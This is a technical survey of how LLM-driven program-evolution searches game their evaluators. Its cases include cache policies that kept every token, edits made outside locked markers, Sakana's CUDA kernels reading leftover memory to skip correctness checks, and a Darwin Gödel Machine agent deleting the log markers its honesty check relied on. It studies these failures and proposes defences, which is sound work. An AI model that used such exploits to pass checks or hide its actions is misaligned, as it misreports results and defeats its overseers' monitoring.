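When a language model reads a prompt, it stores a key and a value (two lists of numbers) for every token (a word or part of a word). It looks these up again for each token it writes. This store is called the KV cache, and with a long prompt it can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens to drop from the cache to save memory. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* used OpenEvolve to evolve policies that run once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to write.

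Each candidate program had two functions. One scored every token for importance, and the other returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator then ran the model with the smaller cache on part of RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in a long text. The model's accuracy became the policy's score.

In four runs of 500 iterations each, the policies had to drop 83% of the tokens. The researchers then tested the winners on the whole benchmark, where they were required to drop 88%, which leaves 491 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. Two of the winners scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. The scores were suspiciously close, so the researchers checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that they had kept every one.

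The cause was a few missing characters:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k best positions
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # what the search produced
```

Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the policy may keep two. Counting from zero, the two highest-scoring tokens are at positions 3 and 1. The function `argpartition` puts their positions last, so it might return 0, 2, 4, 3, 1. The slice `[-k:]` takes the last two. Without it, the program returns all five positions.

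The evaluator never compared the number of positions with the number allowed, and the surrounding code kept every token on the list. The researchers added an assertion that the two numbers must be equal. They also restored the missing ending in both programs and tested them again:

| Policy | Score with 88% of tokens to be dropped |
|---|---|
| Full cache, for comparison | 95.7 |
| Both winners, as evolved | 95.6 |
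| First winner, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second winner, repaired | 27.0 |
| AdaSnapKV, an existing policy | 70.6 |
| FRC, the study's best policy | 84.6 |

The two winners had the same score before the repair, although one was much better at judging which tokens mattered. If a policy keeps every token, its importance scores don't affect the result. Once the ending had disappeared, the evaluator could no longer measure what the search was supposed to improve.

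FRC came from a different run, and the search contributed little to it. The researchers had redesigned the starting program after earlier runs stalled, and that program already scored about 91.2 with 83% of the tokens dropped. Evolution then adjusted two of its three weights, which raised the score by about 0.2.

The repaired evaluator also rejects repeated positions and positions outside the prompt, and it treats a violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. It can't require an exact token count from policies like FRC, which keep whole blocks of 20 tokens. The stated conditions for these policies are that the positions are valid and unique, that there is at least one, and that every prompt in a batch keeps the same number. A policy that kept every block would meet these conditions, so the evaluator relies on the block-selection code to limit how many tokens are kept. Enforcing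 an upper limit on that number would remove this dependence.

### An edit outside the markers

In OpenEvolve, as in AlphaEvolve, special comments mark the part of a file that the search may change. For a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers put only the importance formula inside the markers, so the search could not change the function that selects the tokens.

At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 when 83% of tokens had to be dropped, close to FRC's 91.2. It used the same three measures of importance as FRC, although the run had started from a program that used different ones. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The `[-k:]` ending was missing again, this time from the selection function, which the model was not supposed to edit. The researchers discarded this result and reported the program from iteration 1,073.

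Nothing enforced the markers. OpenEvolve's standard prompt asked the model to improve the program but did not mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same run, another edit had cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to 5.

The researchers propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code, and explaining the rule in the prompt. They did not measure the effect of this fix. They also suggest a stronger model, which might respect the markers without enforcement, but a rule in the editing code doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

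The length check would have caught both failures. Enforcing the markers would have stopped only the second, because in the earlier runs the missing ending was in code that the model was allowed to change. But a length check can also fail if candidates can edit the surrounding code. A program that changed the stored limit from 491 to 4,096 could keep every token and still pass. The evaluator should therefore calculate the limit itself from the prompt's length and the required percentage.

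### Sakana's GPU kernels

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI published a system for writing fast GPU code. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and a kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and then evolved faster versions. The evaluator timed each kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's, allowing for small numerical differences.

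The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 operations in the KernelBench benchmark. The median speed-up was 1.34 times over all 250 operations and 1.52 times over the 186 successes. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported much larger speed-ups for individual operations, including up to 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales data inside a neural network, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

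Sakana had also released thousands of the kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined them and that some turned out to be bogus. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the episode, reproduces Sakana's 22 February statement, in which the company credits a reader whose handle is main_horse.

According to Sakana's correction, the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Such an exploit can be simple, because GPU libraries often reuse memory without clearing it. If an evaluator calculates the correct answer, frees the memory that holds it and then runs a candidate kernel, the kernel may get the same block of memory for its output. It can then return the correct answer without calculating anything, in close to zero time.

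According to the correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark. Sakana apologized, said it had made the evaluator more robust and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha put the likely gains at 10% to 100%, or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

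### Correct answers to badly chosen tasks

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. A new version of their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks, or 1.49 times after they excluded flawed tasks.

Two of the published kernels show what was wrong with the tasks. One task applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, to a list with only one number. The result is always 1, and the steps after it don't depend on the input either. The evolved kernel just writes in the constant, so it appears 123.6 times faster than PyTorch. Its output is correct, but the speedup has no practical use because the answer never changes.

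Another task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, that takes a million multiplications, compared with a billion for the general method. The evolved kernel ran 51.2 times faster than the benchmark's PyTorch version, which didn't use this shortcut. A programmer could get most of that gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

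An evaluator with perfect isolation would still have accepted both kernels, because the problem lay in the choice of tasks and in the slow code the evaluator used for comparison.

The team excluded more than 80 of the 200 tasks. Some had outputs that were always close to zero, so a wrong answer might fall within the permitted error. Others had outputs that hardly changed with the input. The team made most of the exclusions by asking a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the PyTorch code was inefficient, so the 1.49 figure partly depends on that model's judgment.

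The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel's correctness with several sets of starting values and input sizes. On these tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. The search still measured speed on only one input size, so Lange and colleagues timed the best kernels on sizes it had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex neural network block kept it.

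### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system co-developed by Sakana AI researchers, evolves a coding agent by letting it modify its own code. The system runs each new version on a set of programming tests and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had not. Their evaluator relied on markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One version of the agent got a high score by removing the markers, so the evaluator detected no false claims even though the agent had not become more honest.

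The agent didn't need to modify the evaluator, because the code that wrote the evidence was part of the agent. In a safer design, the system that runs the tools would keep its own record of each use, stored where the agent can't change it. The evaluator could then compare the agent's claims with that record.

### Isolation, assertions and hidden inputs

The same principle applies to the CUDA evaluator. An isolated evaluator runs each candidate in a separate process that cannot write to the evaluator's files or read the memory that holds the expected answer. It accepts only plain data, such as a list of numbers, and does its own counting. This would block both a kernel that returns a leftover answer and the trick from the AlphaEvolve study in which a program redefined the length of a list. None of the studies here measured how much isolation alone reduces cheating.

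*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* introduced Vesper, a 2026 system that replaces single calls to a language model with coding agents that can read files, run tests and fix their own errors. Each agent works in a separate copy of the project, so four can run at once without overwriting each other's files. This isolation alone does not protect the evaluator, because each copy includes the evaluation code. An agent could edit the code that judges it unless the system calculates the final score with a clean copy.

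Assertions have the clearest measured effect, since checking the number of tokens showed that two scores of 95.6 should have been 68.2 and 27.0. They are also easy to run on every candidate, but each one covers only a condition that somebody thought of. Wang and colleagues write that users must design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand before a search begins. That is hard, because a single missing comparison can invalidate a run.

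ThetaEvolve gives invalid solutions a score of −0.1 and programs that produce no solution −0.2. It can also train the language model on these scores during the search. An undetected hack could then do more damage than in OpenEvolve, because the system would store the program and also reward the model for producing it.

Hiding the test inputs, or generating new ones for each test, prevents a program from memorizing the answers. Neither would have helped with the softmax task, where the same answer is correct for every input. Varying input sizes is a separate precaution, and the timing tests on robust-kbench show why it matters for speed as well as correctness.

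Another defence is to reject scores that are physically impossible. For example, a chip that multiplies two 10,000×10,000 matrices has to read both, which is 400 megabytes if each number takes two bytes. At 4 terabytes per second, that takes 0.1 milliseconds, so a kernel with a shorter measured time has skipped some of the work or tampered with the clock.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a defence that combines limits of this kind with expert-written rules and a language-model judge. When the judge flags a new trick with very high confidence, the trick becomes a simple rule that is quick to apply. The paper covers three public competitions to speed up code for AMD's GPUs, in which people and coding agents could read the evaluation code. After the organizers introduced KernelGuard, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to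 0.37% (152 of 40,998).

That is a large drop, but it comes from comparing two periods rather than two groups of similar submissions. Participants may have stopped trying known tricks, which would be a benefit, or switched to tricks that KernelGuard doesn't recognize, which the count would miss.

### Screening candidates before they become parents

The critique agent in the AlphaEvolve interface reviews an evaluator before the search begins. In Vesper, a second agent instead reads each candidate program after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

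Vesper's settings show why it is important to do this early. The system has five islands with at most five programs each. It chooses a parent from the top 20% of an island with a probability of 0.7, and on a full island the top 20% is a single program. A hack with the highest score on its island would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new programs there.

Descendants that keep the hack also get high scores and push legitimate programs out of the remaining places. After every 50 programs, the system copies the best programs from each island to its neighbours. The islands form a ring, so a hack could reach all five within about 100 programs. A slightly better legitimate program cannot regain the top place, because it would have to beat a false score. In the cache study, the program from iteration 1,073 lost its place in this way.

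The Vesper team tested the screening on one problem, packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Every setting had two runs and the same budget of 40 million tokens. The programs came from either GPT-5.2-Codex or the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and the smaller model always did the screening. Some runs also gave the agents a database of earlier attempts:

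| Model that wrote the programs | Database | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score with screening | Best valid score without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

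Without screening, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The team later ignored every score above 3. That limit is safe because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's. If the radii are r₁ to r₂₆, then π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) is at most 1, so the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

On this evidence, screening did not improve the results. Its best score matched that of the runs that used only the simple limit, and it did worse in the other three settings. It also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The results also weaken the argument that one hack ruins the rest of a search, since the runs with absurd scores still found excellent packings. Two runs per setting are too few to settle either question.

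Circle packing may be an easy case for a simple limit, because the hacks produced such extreme scores. The best known packings score about 2.636, so a false score of 2.7 would be below both 2.88 and 3 and look like a new record. Many problems have no known limit, and a second agent would be more useful for those if its judgments are accurate.

The Vesper paper reports how many programs the agent flagged, but not how many of those were really hacks or how many hacks it missed. Neither number can be calculated from the share of programs flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are hacks, and the agent flags 90% of them along with 5% of the legitimate programs. It would flag 45 hacks and about 48 legitimate programs, or 9% of the total, which is close to one of the rates in the table. More than half of its rejections would be mistakes, and five hacks could still become parents.

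The zeros in the table are also hard to interpret, because the smaller model judged its own programs and may miss its own hacks. It produced no impossible scores in the runs without screening, which is some reassurance but doesn't rule out subtler hacks. The paper concludes that more capable models cheat more, but a comparison of two models on one problem is weak evidence for that.

The closest measurement of such a judge's accuracy comes from Sakana's revised system, which used language models to look for ordinary errors in kernels before running them. The models were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels. With this filter, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on the simpler half of the tasks, which involved running a network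 rather than training it.

Sakana's filter can tolerate these mistakes because the kernels that pass still have to run on a GPU and produce the right output, so the test will normally catch a broken kernel that the filter approves. Vesper's agent works after the evaluator, so a hack that it approves goes straight into the pool of parents. The agent may also be poor at catching flaws like the missing `[-k:]`, because the line looks ordinary without it. Counting the tokens would catch that flaw every time.

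## Evaluators built from data: scientific software and classifiers

An evaluator can check exactly whether a cache policy keeps the permitted number of tokens. Much scientific software has no such test, because its users want good predictions about data that nobody has collected yet. The evaluator can only run a candidate program on an existing dataset and measure its errors. Even without cheating, this score can mislead, because the program may do well on those examples by luck or the examples may differ from the data it is later used on.

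### A tree search for scientific software

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) searches for software that scores well on a dataset. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which *Nature* published in May 2026. ERA uses the same kind of loop as AlphaEvolve, but the language model rewrites a single earlier program each time, often guided by a summary of a published method.

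ERA keeps every program in one tree, in which each program's children are rewrites of it. To choose the next program to rewrite, it calculates a value for every program in the tree and takes the highest:

rank + (1/n) · √N / (1 + v)

Here, rank is the program's position when ERA sorts all n programs by score, v is one plus the number of its descendants, and N is the sum of v over the whole tree. The second term favors programs that ERA has rarely built on. Suppose ranks run from 0 to 1, n is 100 and N is 400. A program with rank 0.95 and 18 descendants gets 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96. One with rank 0.90 and no descendants gets 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, so ERA rewrites that one next. Using ranks also limits the effect of an inflated score, because it can't lift a program above first place.

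Aygün and colleagues tuned ERA on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They then tested it on six benchmarks from science and engineering.

One of these concerns data on which genes are active in each of thousands of single cells. When researchers combine such data from several laboratories, differences in equipment and handling get mixed up with real differences between cells. Batch integration software tries to remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. OpenProblems, a public benchmark, scores this software with 13 measures on each of six datasets, for 78 measurements in all.

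To keep the benchmark out of the search, the team scored candidates on 20,000 cells from a different dataset. They ran three searches for each method, used another 20,000 cells to choose among the three winners, and only then ran the chosen program on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells. ERA's versions of eight of nine published methods beat the originals. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method, partly because it combined two existing methods. In total, 40 of the 87 ideas the team tried beat every method on the public leaderboard.

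The gains therefore carried over to new datasets, but some programs ran out of memory or time. One search produced a program that completed only 30 of the 78 measurements. The benchmark's datasets average about 290,000 cells, and Aygün and colleagues note that a search on 20,000 cells did not select against programs that run out of memory or time. The score also didn't measure whether a program used the intended method. Experts read 33 of the programs and found two that had substituted a different one.

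### Forecasts and other tests

For COVID-19, the score came from a forecasting hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Teams predict hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The Weighted Interval Score is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast's ranges are narrow and still contain the true number. The hub combines the teams' forecasts into an ensemble, which is the usual benchmark.

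ERA chose a model for each period by its score on the previous six weeks, then used it to forecast weeks excluded from the search. Its average score over the 2024–25 season was 26, against 29 for the ensemble. The comparison may favor ERA, because it used admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the teams had only the figures available when they made each forecast.

Aygün and colleagues also compared dozens of strategies on three weeks in April 2025. Fourteen beat the ensemble, which scored 12.85 (lower is better). The best, a hybrid of two earlier methods, scored 11.63. The main model, which had won over the season, did worse than the ensemble, scoring 14.39. The winning hybrid had come second on the earlier validation weeks, so its success is unlikely to be luck alone. Three weeks are still a small sample, even with 52 places in each, because a change in the epidemic's direction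 can throw off many forecasts at once.

Live forecasting is a stricter test because the answers don't exist yet. Google Research (2026), in *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance*, reports that it has submitted weekly flu forecasts since November 2025 and COVID-19 forecasts since late 2025, and has ranked at or near the top of both public leaderboards. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is also a consultant on the project. According to that April post, RSV had no public leaderboard. Three weeks later, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, claimed to rank at or near the top of public CDC leaderboards for all three viruses. Unless an RSV leaderboard appeared in between, the RSV ranking rests on Google's own analysis.

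ERA also did well on three other benchmarks:

| Task | Data that scored the search | Result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult integrals | 19 integrals that a standard library gets wrong | 17 of 19 others correct to within 3% |
| General forecasting, one program per dataset | Validation parts of 92 datasets | Ahead of the whole leaderboard of 18 May 2025 |
| Activity of 71,721 neurons in a zebrafish | 10% of the recording | Lower error than earlier methods, except one step ahead |

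Solving 17 of 19 test integrals is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 99%. The forecasting benchmark's maintainers corrected its data and scoring in July 2025, after the experiment, so the forecasting result comes from a version with known faults. ERA also wrote a single program for all the forecasting datasets. It includes holiday calendars for six countries, so it may be less useful for data from elsewhere.

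### A model that failed on new stimuli

The held-out part of the zebrafish recording covers the same visual stimuli as the part used to score the search, so a model could do well by learning only how the fish's brain responds to those stimuli. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using the same tree search on a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit they knew exactly.

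The simulated fish watched four patterns of moving stripes. The team used data from three patterns for training, validation and testing, and held out the fourth. On new data from those three patterns, the best model's error was almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern, its accuracy fell sharply. The model had largely ignored the connections that carry visual signals forward and relied on memory within a later layer, which the real circuit does not have.

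Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search a wiring diagram, which showed which connections exist but not how strong they are. The new best model was much more accurate on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in connection strengths was more than 30 times lower.

They also found that an evaluator can rank the correct model below a useless one. When they removed the visual input from the true circuit, its predictions decayed to rest while the recorded activity continued, so its error was larger than that of a baseline that predicted the recent average. More data of the same sort would not help, because the evaluator lacks an input that the mechanism needs.

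### DNA sequencing and power grids

In their May 2026 progress report, Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, reducing variant detection errors by 30%. PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing machines, uses this neural network to merge several imperfect readings of one DNA molecule into a single sequence. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from a reference genome.

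PacBio's *Improving HiFi sequencing accuracy with Google DeepConsensus and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains the change. During training, a loss function compares the predicted sequence with the true one, after aligning them to allow for missing or extra letters. Google had earlier tried limiting this comparison to a narrow band of plausible alignments, but saw no gain and left the code in place. AlphaEvolve found that code and tuned it into a version that improved accuracy, which the Google team then extended with help from AlphaEvolve and Gemini.

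PacBio reports that the share of readings with at most one error per 1,000 letters rose from 47.9% to 53.2%. It doesn't mention the 30% figure, which measures mistakes in finding variants. Neither company names the genomes it tested or gives the number of errors before and after. The original paper, *DeepConsensus improves the accuracy of sequences with a gap-aware sequence transformer*, does report that its 24% reduction came from two sequencing cells of a sample called HG003. Technology Networks, a science news site, reports that PacBio is shipping the update that includes the new version, so outsiders should now be able to test it.

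The power-grid result concerns AC optimal power flow, which means setting each power station's output to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages and line loads within limits. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions, and Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the share that satisfy the constraints from 14% to over 88%. If every solution that violates them needs repair by a slower method, repairs fall from 86 to fewer than 12 per 100 cases.

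A computer can check whether a proposed solution is feasible, up to some tolerance, but the 88% is an average over test cases that Novikov and colleagues don't describe. The figure would probably change with the size of the grid or the pattern of demand. It also doesn't measure cost, and a feasible solution can be expensive. Pushmeet Kohli of Google describes the result as a demonstration of potential "in simulations", so it is not evidence about a working grid.

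### Designing classifiers with AlphaEvolve

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between search scores and test results in more detail. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. The team at Google DeepMind wanted probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

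AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe and minimized a weighted average of error rates on several validation datasets. One run produced about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and what the researchers describe as the best possible performance.

The improvement was still smaller on test data than on validation data. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early drop in validation error to luck. Probes are trained from random starting points, and some happen to give better weighted scores. The researchers therefore had the evaluator train each design from several starting points. To decide whether to use more computing on this, they also simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

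In another run, which evolved a prompt instead of a probe, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced text so long that it crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the model's missing responses as successes. Counting them as failures reduced the problem. Kramár and colleagues call this reward hacking unintentional and report that such surprising failures were common.

Fixing them took much of the work. The team would build the evaluator and its surrounding code, run a small search, and investigate why other measures lagged behind the one AlphaEvolve was optimizing. Then they ran a larger search, which often exposed new computing bottlenecks. They recommend AlphaEvolve for safety problems that researchers can express as one or a few numbers, but warn of "a large overhead" in building a successful environment.

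### Selection on noise

The gap between search and test scores appears even when an evaluator has no bug and no program exploits it. Suppose a search scores 10,000 equally good candidates, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The top-scoring candidate is the one with the largest error, so on average it looks about 3.85s better than it is, even though the search has made no progress.

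The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |
| 10,000 | 3.85s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s |

For a classifier that is 90% accurate, scored on 1,000 examples, the standard error s is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If 10,000 such classifiers made independent errors, the best would score about 93.7%, an apparent cut in errors of more than a third. It would still be 90% accurate on new examples. In a real search the inflation is usually smaller, because related programs make many of the same mistakes.

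Candidates usually differ in true quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of s, the highest of 10,000 scores will be about 5.4s above the average, but only half of that gain will be real. A lucky score can also slow later progress. Once a program has a score that is 3.85s too high, a new program that is truly 2s better will outscore it only about 3% of the time.

Small differences between search methods need the same caution. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with taking the best of 1,000 separate answers, using five language models on two tasks. ERA won nine of the ten comparisons, but one win was 84.56 to 85.03 on a task where results typically vary by about 1 between experiments. The scores were also the best of three experiments and came from the validation data.

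### What the remedies cost

Averaging k independent measurements divides the noise by √k, so halving it takes four times as much computing. Repeating the measurement only for the leaders takes much less. Running the top 100 of 10,000 candidates another 20 times each adds 20% to the number of runs. If the final choice uses only the new scores, the inflation for equally good candidates falls from 3.85s to about 0.56s, which is 2.51s divided by √20.

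Training a program from several starting points makes its score more stable, but it reduces only the errors that change from run to run. If every run uses the same 1,000 examples, a program that happens to suit those examples will have that advantage every time. Choosing programs for their fit to a particular set of examples is called overfitting to the validation set, and reducing it takes more examples or different ones.

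Scoring the winner once on fresh data removes the inflation, because the choice did not depend on those data, but the new score is still noisy. With 1,000 fresh examples, the standard error for the 90% classifier is 0.95 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.25 points takes 14,400 examples. Experts may have to label the examples by hand, and the team can't use them for training or for the search.

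Held-out data also lose their value if a team keeps acting on the results. Testing ten equally good winners on the same test set and reporting the best one again inflates the reported score by 1.54s. Kramár and colleagues recommend comparing results with held-out measures and then revising the evaluator. This is a good way to find faults, but it gradually turns those measures into validation data. A team can keep a separate test set and use it only once, but if the result is disappointing, the team needs new data to test any repair.

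New data can be slow to arrive. ERA forecasts flu up to four weeks ahead, so scoring a forecast takes up to a month, and a model can be tested on a full winter only once a year.

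## How misspecified evaluators fail across the cases

A program can get the top score in a search without doing what its user wanted, and luck is one of several ways this can happen. The table compares evaluators from mathematics, computing and data science, including some with no known failure.

| Case | Wanted | Scored | Evaluator | Failure | Exposed by | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | Large sets with no line | Size, after a check for lines | Exact | None known | – | – |
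| Bin packing | A good packing rule | Bins used on sample lists | Exact on the sample, approximate beyond it | One rule came last on all 12 datasets of a wider benchmark | Outside researchers | None; the rule suits only its own workload |
| 4×4 matrices | Cheaper multiplication | Number of multiplications in a correct method | Exact | Correct method, but with complex numbers and many additions | The method's coefficients | Other researchers rewrote it with fractions |
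| Function overlaps | Large overlap at every shift | Overlaps estimated from sample points | Approximate | Irregular functions with impossible scores | The scores themselves | On related problems, step functions with exact maxima |
| Triangle density | The curve of lowest values | Area under straight lines between points | Approximate | Area below the true minimum | A known theorem | A proven bound instead of straight lines |
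| Fast gadget evaluator | Speed and correct counts | Speed, with answers tested on sample graphs | Approximate | Some incorrect evaluators passed | A language-model judge | Brute-force check of the final gadgets |
| Quantum circuits | Circuits that need fewer resources | Resource count in a formal specification | Exact | Lower count without a better circuit | Researchers and agents | Revised specification |
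| Data-center scheduling | More usable capacity | Simulated capacity on past jobs | Approximate | None reported | – | – |
| Ranking functions | A function valid for infinitely many shapes | Results on 71 shapes | Approximate | Perfect score, then a shape that broke it | The user and GPT-5.2 Pro | More test shapes |
| Cache eviction | Accuracy with few tokens kept | Accuracy, with no count of tokens | Approximate | Policies kept every token | Researchers, after a suspiciously good score | A count of tokens |
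| Sakana's GPU kernels | Fast, correct code | Running time and match with PyTorch | Approximate | Kernels avoided the correctness check | Outside readers | A more robust evaluator |
| Simulated zebrafish | A model of the neural circuit | Prediction error on three visual patterns | Approximate | Accuracy fell sharply on a fourth | A held-out pattern | A wiring diagram for the search |
| Cyberattack classifiers | Low error on new data | Error on validation data | Approximate | Part of the gain was luck | Test data | Several training runs per design |

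Every object that the exact evaluators accepted had the property they tested for. The quantum specification failed because the property it tested for was not quite the one the researchers wanted.

### Six causes

Some evaluators leave out a condition that their author took for granted. The cache evaluator was valid only if every policy dropped tokens, but it did not count them. How suspicious the false winner's score looks depends on what the missing condition allows. A hundred copies of one grid point get an absurd score. A cache policy that drops nothing scores almost the same as the full cache, which looks excellent unless one knows that losing most of the tokens should reduce accuracy somewhat. In the processor simulator, the false gain was close to what a good new policy might achieve. Users can catch these failures by examining what the program returned or did, but not by watching the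 score.

When an evaluator tests a condition only approximately, the size of the error it allows determines how plausible the winning solution looks. If it checks a function only at grid points, the function can dip without limit between them, and its score soon exceeds what is possible. A user who knows a bound will notice. A tolerance limits the gain, so if circles may overlap by a millionth of a unit, the score rises so little that it still looks plausible, and someone has to run the solution through a stricter check.

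Programs that tamper with types, memory or locked code can produce almost any score, because they change the measurement itself. Selection favors the most extreme of them, so the winner often looks absurd, like the circle packings with scores above 10 billion. A cap on the score removes those but keeps any tampering program that scores just below it. Whether a score looks absurd also depends on the reader. Sakana announced speed-ups of more than 100 times, and outside readers found the kernels that skipped the correctness check. A programmer can find tampering by reading the code or by rerunning the program with access only to its input.

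When a program fits only the test instances, its score is correct and its output is valid, so the problem goes unnoticed until someone tries other instances. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coding agents that build whole systems, such as a database, against visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests combine them. On 30 tasks, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Anyone who read that code would notice, but features that work separately and fail together are much harder to spot without the hidden tests.

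Selection on noise is even harder to spot, because the winning program has no fault. Its score is slightly better than its true performance, and only a new measurement reveals the difference.

A score can also be correct and measure the wrong quantity. The 4×4 method does use 48 multiplications, and the kernel that hard-codes a constant does return the right answer, so repeating the measurement or proving the result formally would not help. High-scoring results like these usually look plausible, and the people who would use them are best placed to notice the problem. Someone who multiplies small matrices, for example, would soon notice the extra additions.

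### The arithmetic of search pressure

Suppose that a share p of proposals exploits a flaw and that the proposals are independent. The chance that N proposals include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each proposal has probability p = 0.0001 of exploiting the flaw, a run of 10,000 proposals has a 63% chance of including at least one exploit, while a trial run of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance. The short experiments that Bäuerle and colleagues observed before long runs are therefore likely to catch common exploits but miss rare ones.

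Many evaluators have more than one flaw. If an evaluator has five flaws, each exploited by a different 1 in 10,000 proposals, a run of 10,000 proposals has a 99.3% chance of including at least one exploit. Fixing one flaw lowers that chance only to 98.2%.

Users rarely know p, but *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* allows a rough estimate. The same few characters disappeared from the winning program in three of five runs, which had 3,500 iterations in total, or about once every 1,200 iterations. At that rate, a run of 10,000 iterations would almost certainly lose them. The estimate could be too low because it counts only exploits that reached the top of the population, or too high because researchers are more likely to describe runs in which something went wrong.

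Selection then spreads the exploit. With p = 0.0001 and no selection, 10,000 proposals contain one exploit on average. Suppose instead that the first exploit appears at proposal 5,000 and its program ranks first, half of the later proposals build on that program, and 90% of those keep the exploit. About 2,250 of the remaining 5,000 programs will contain it, even without counting programs that build on its descendants.

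Selection also makes complicated exploits much more likely. Suppose an exploit needs two separate changes, each with a 0.0001 probability of appearing in a given proposal. Only one proposal in 100 million would contain both, so 10,000 independent proposals would have a 0.01% chance of finding the exploit. If one particular change raises the score by itself, the search can keep the program that contains it. If every later proposal builds on that program, the chance rises to about 26%.

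The formula can be wrong in either direction because real proposals are not independent. Proposals in one run resemble each other, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that the share of added lines that repeated deleted ones grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. Ten thousand similar proposals therefore amount to fewer than ten thousand independent attempts. For example, if half of all runs never come near a flaw and the other half exploit it with probability 0.0002 per proposal, the average probability is still 0.0001, but only 43% of runs contain an exploit after ten thousand proposals.

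The share p can also rise during a run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on text-based games and found that, for most models and games, cheating became more frequent as the tasks got harder. Agents that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. A program database could have a similar effect, since it puts earlier exploits into later prompts.

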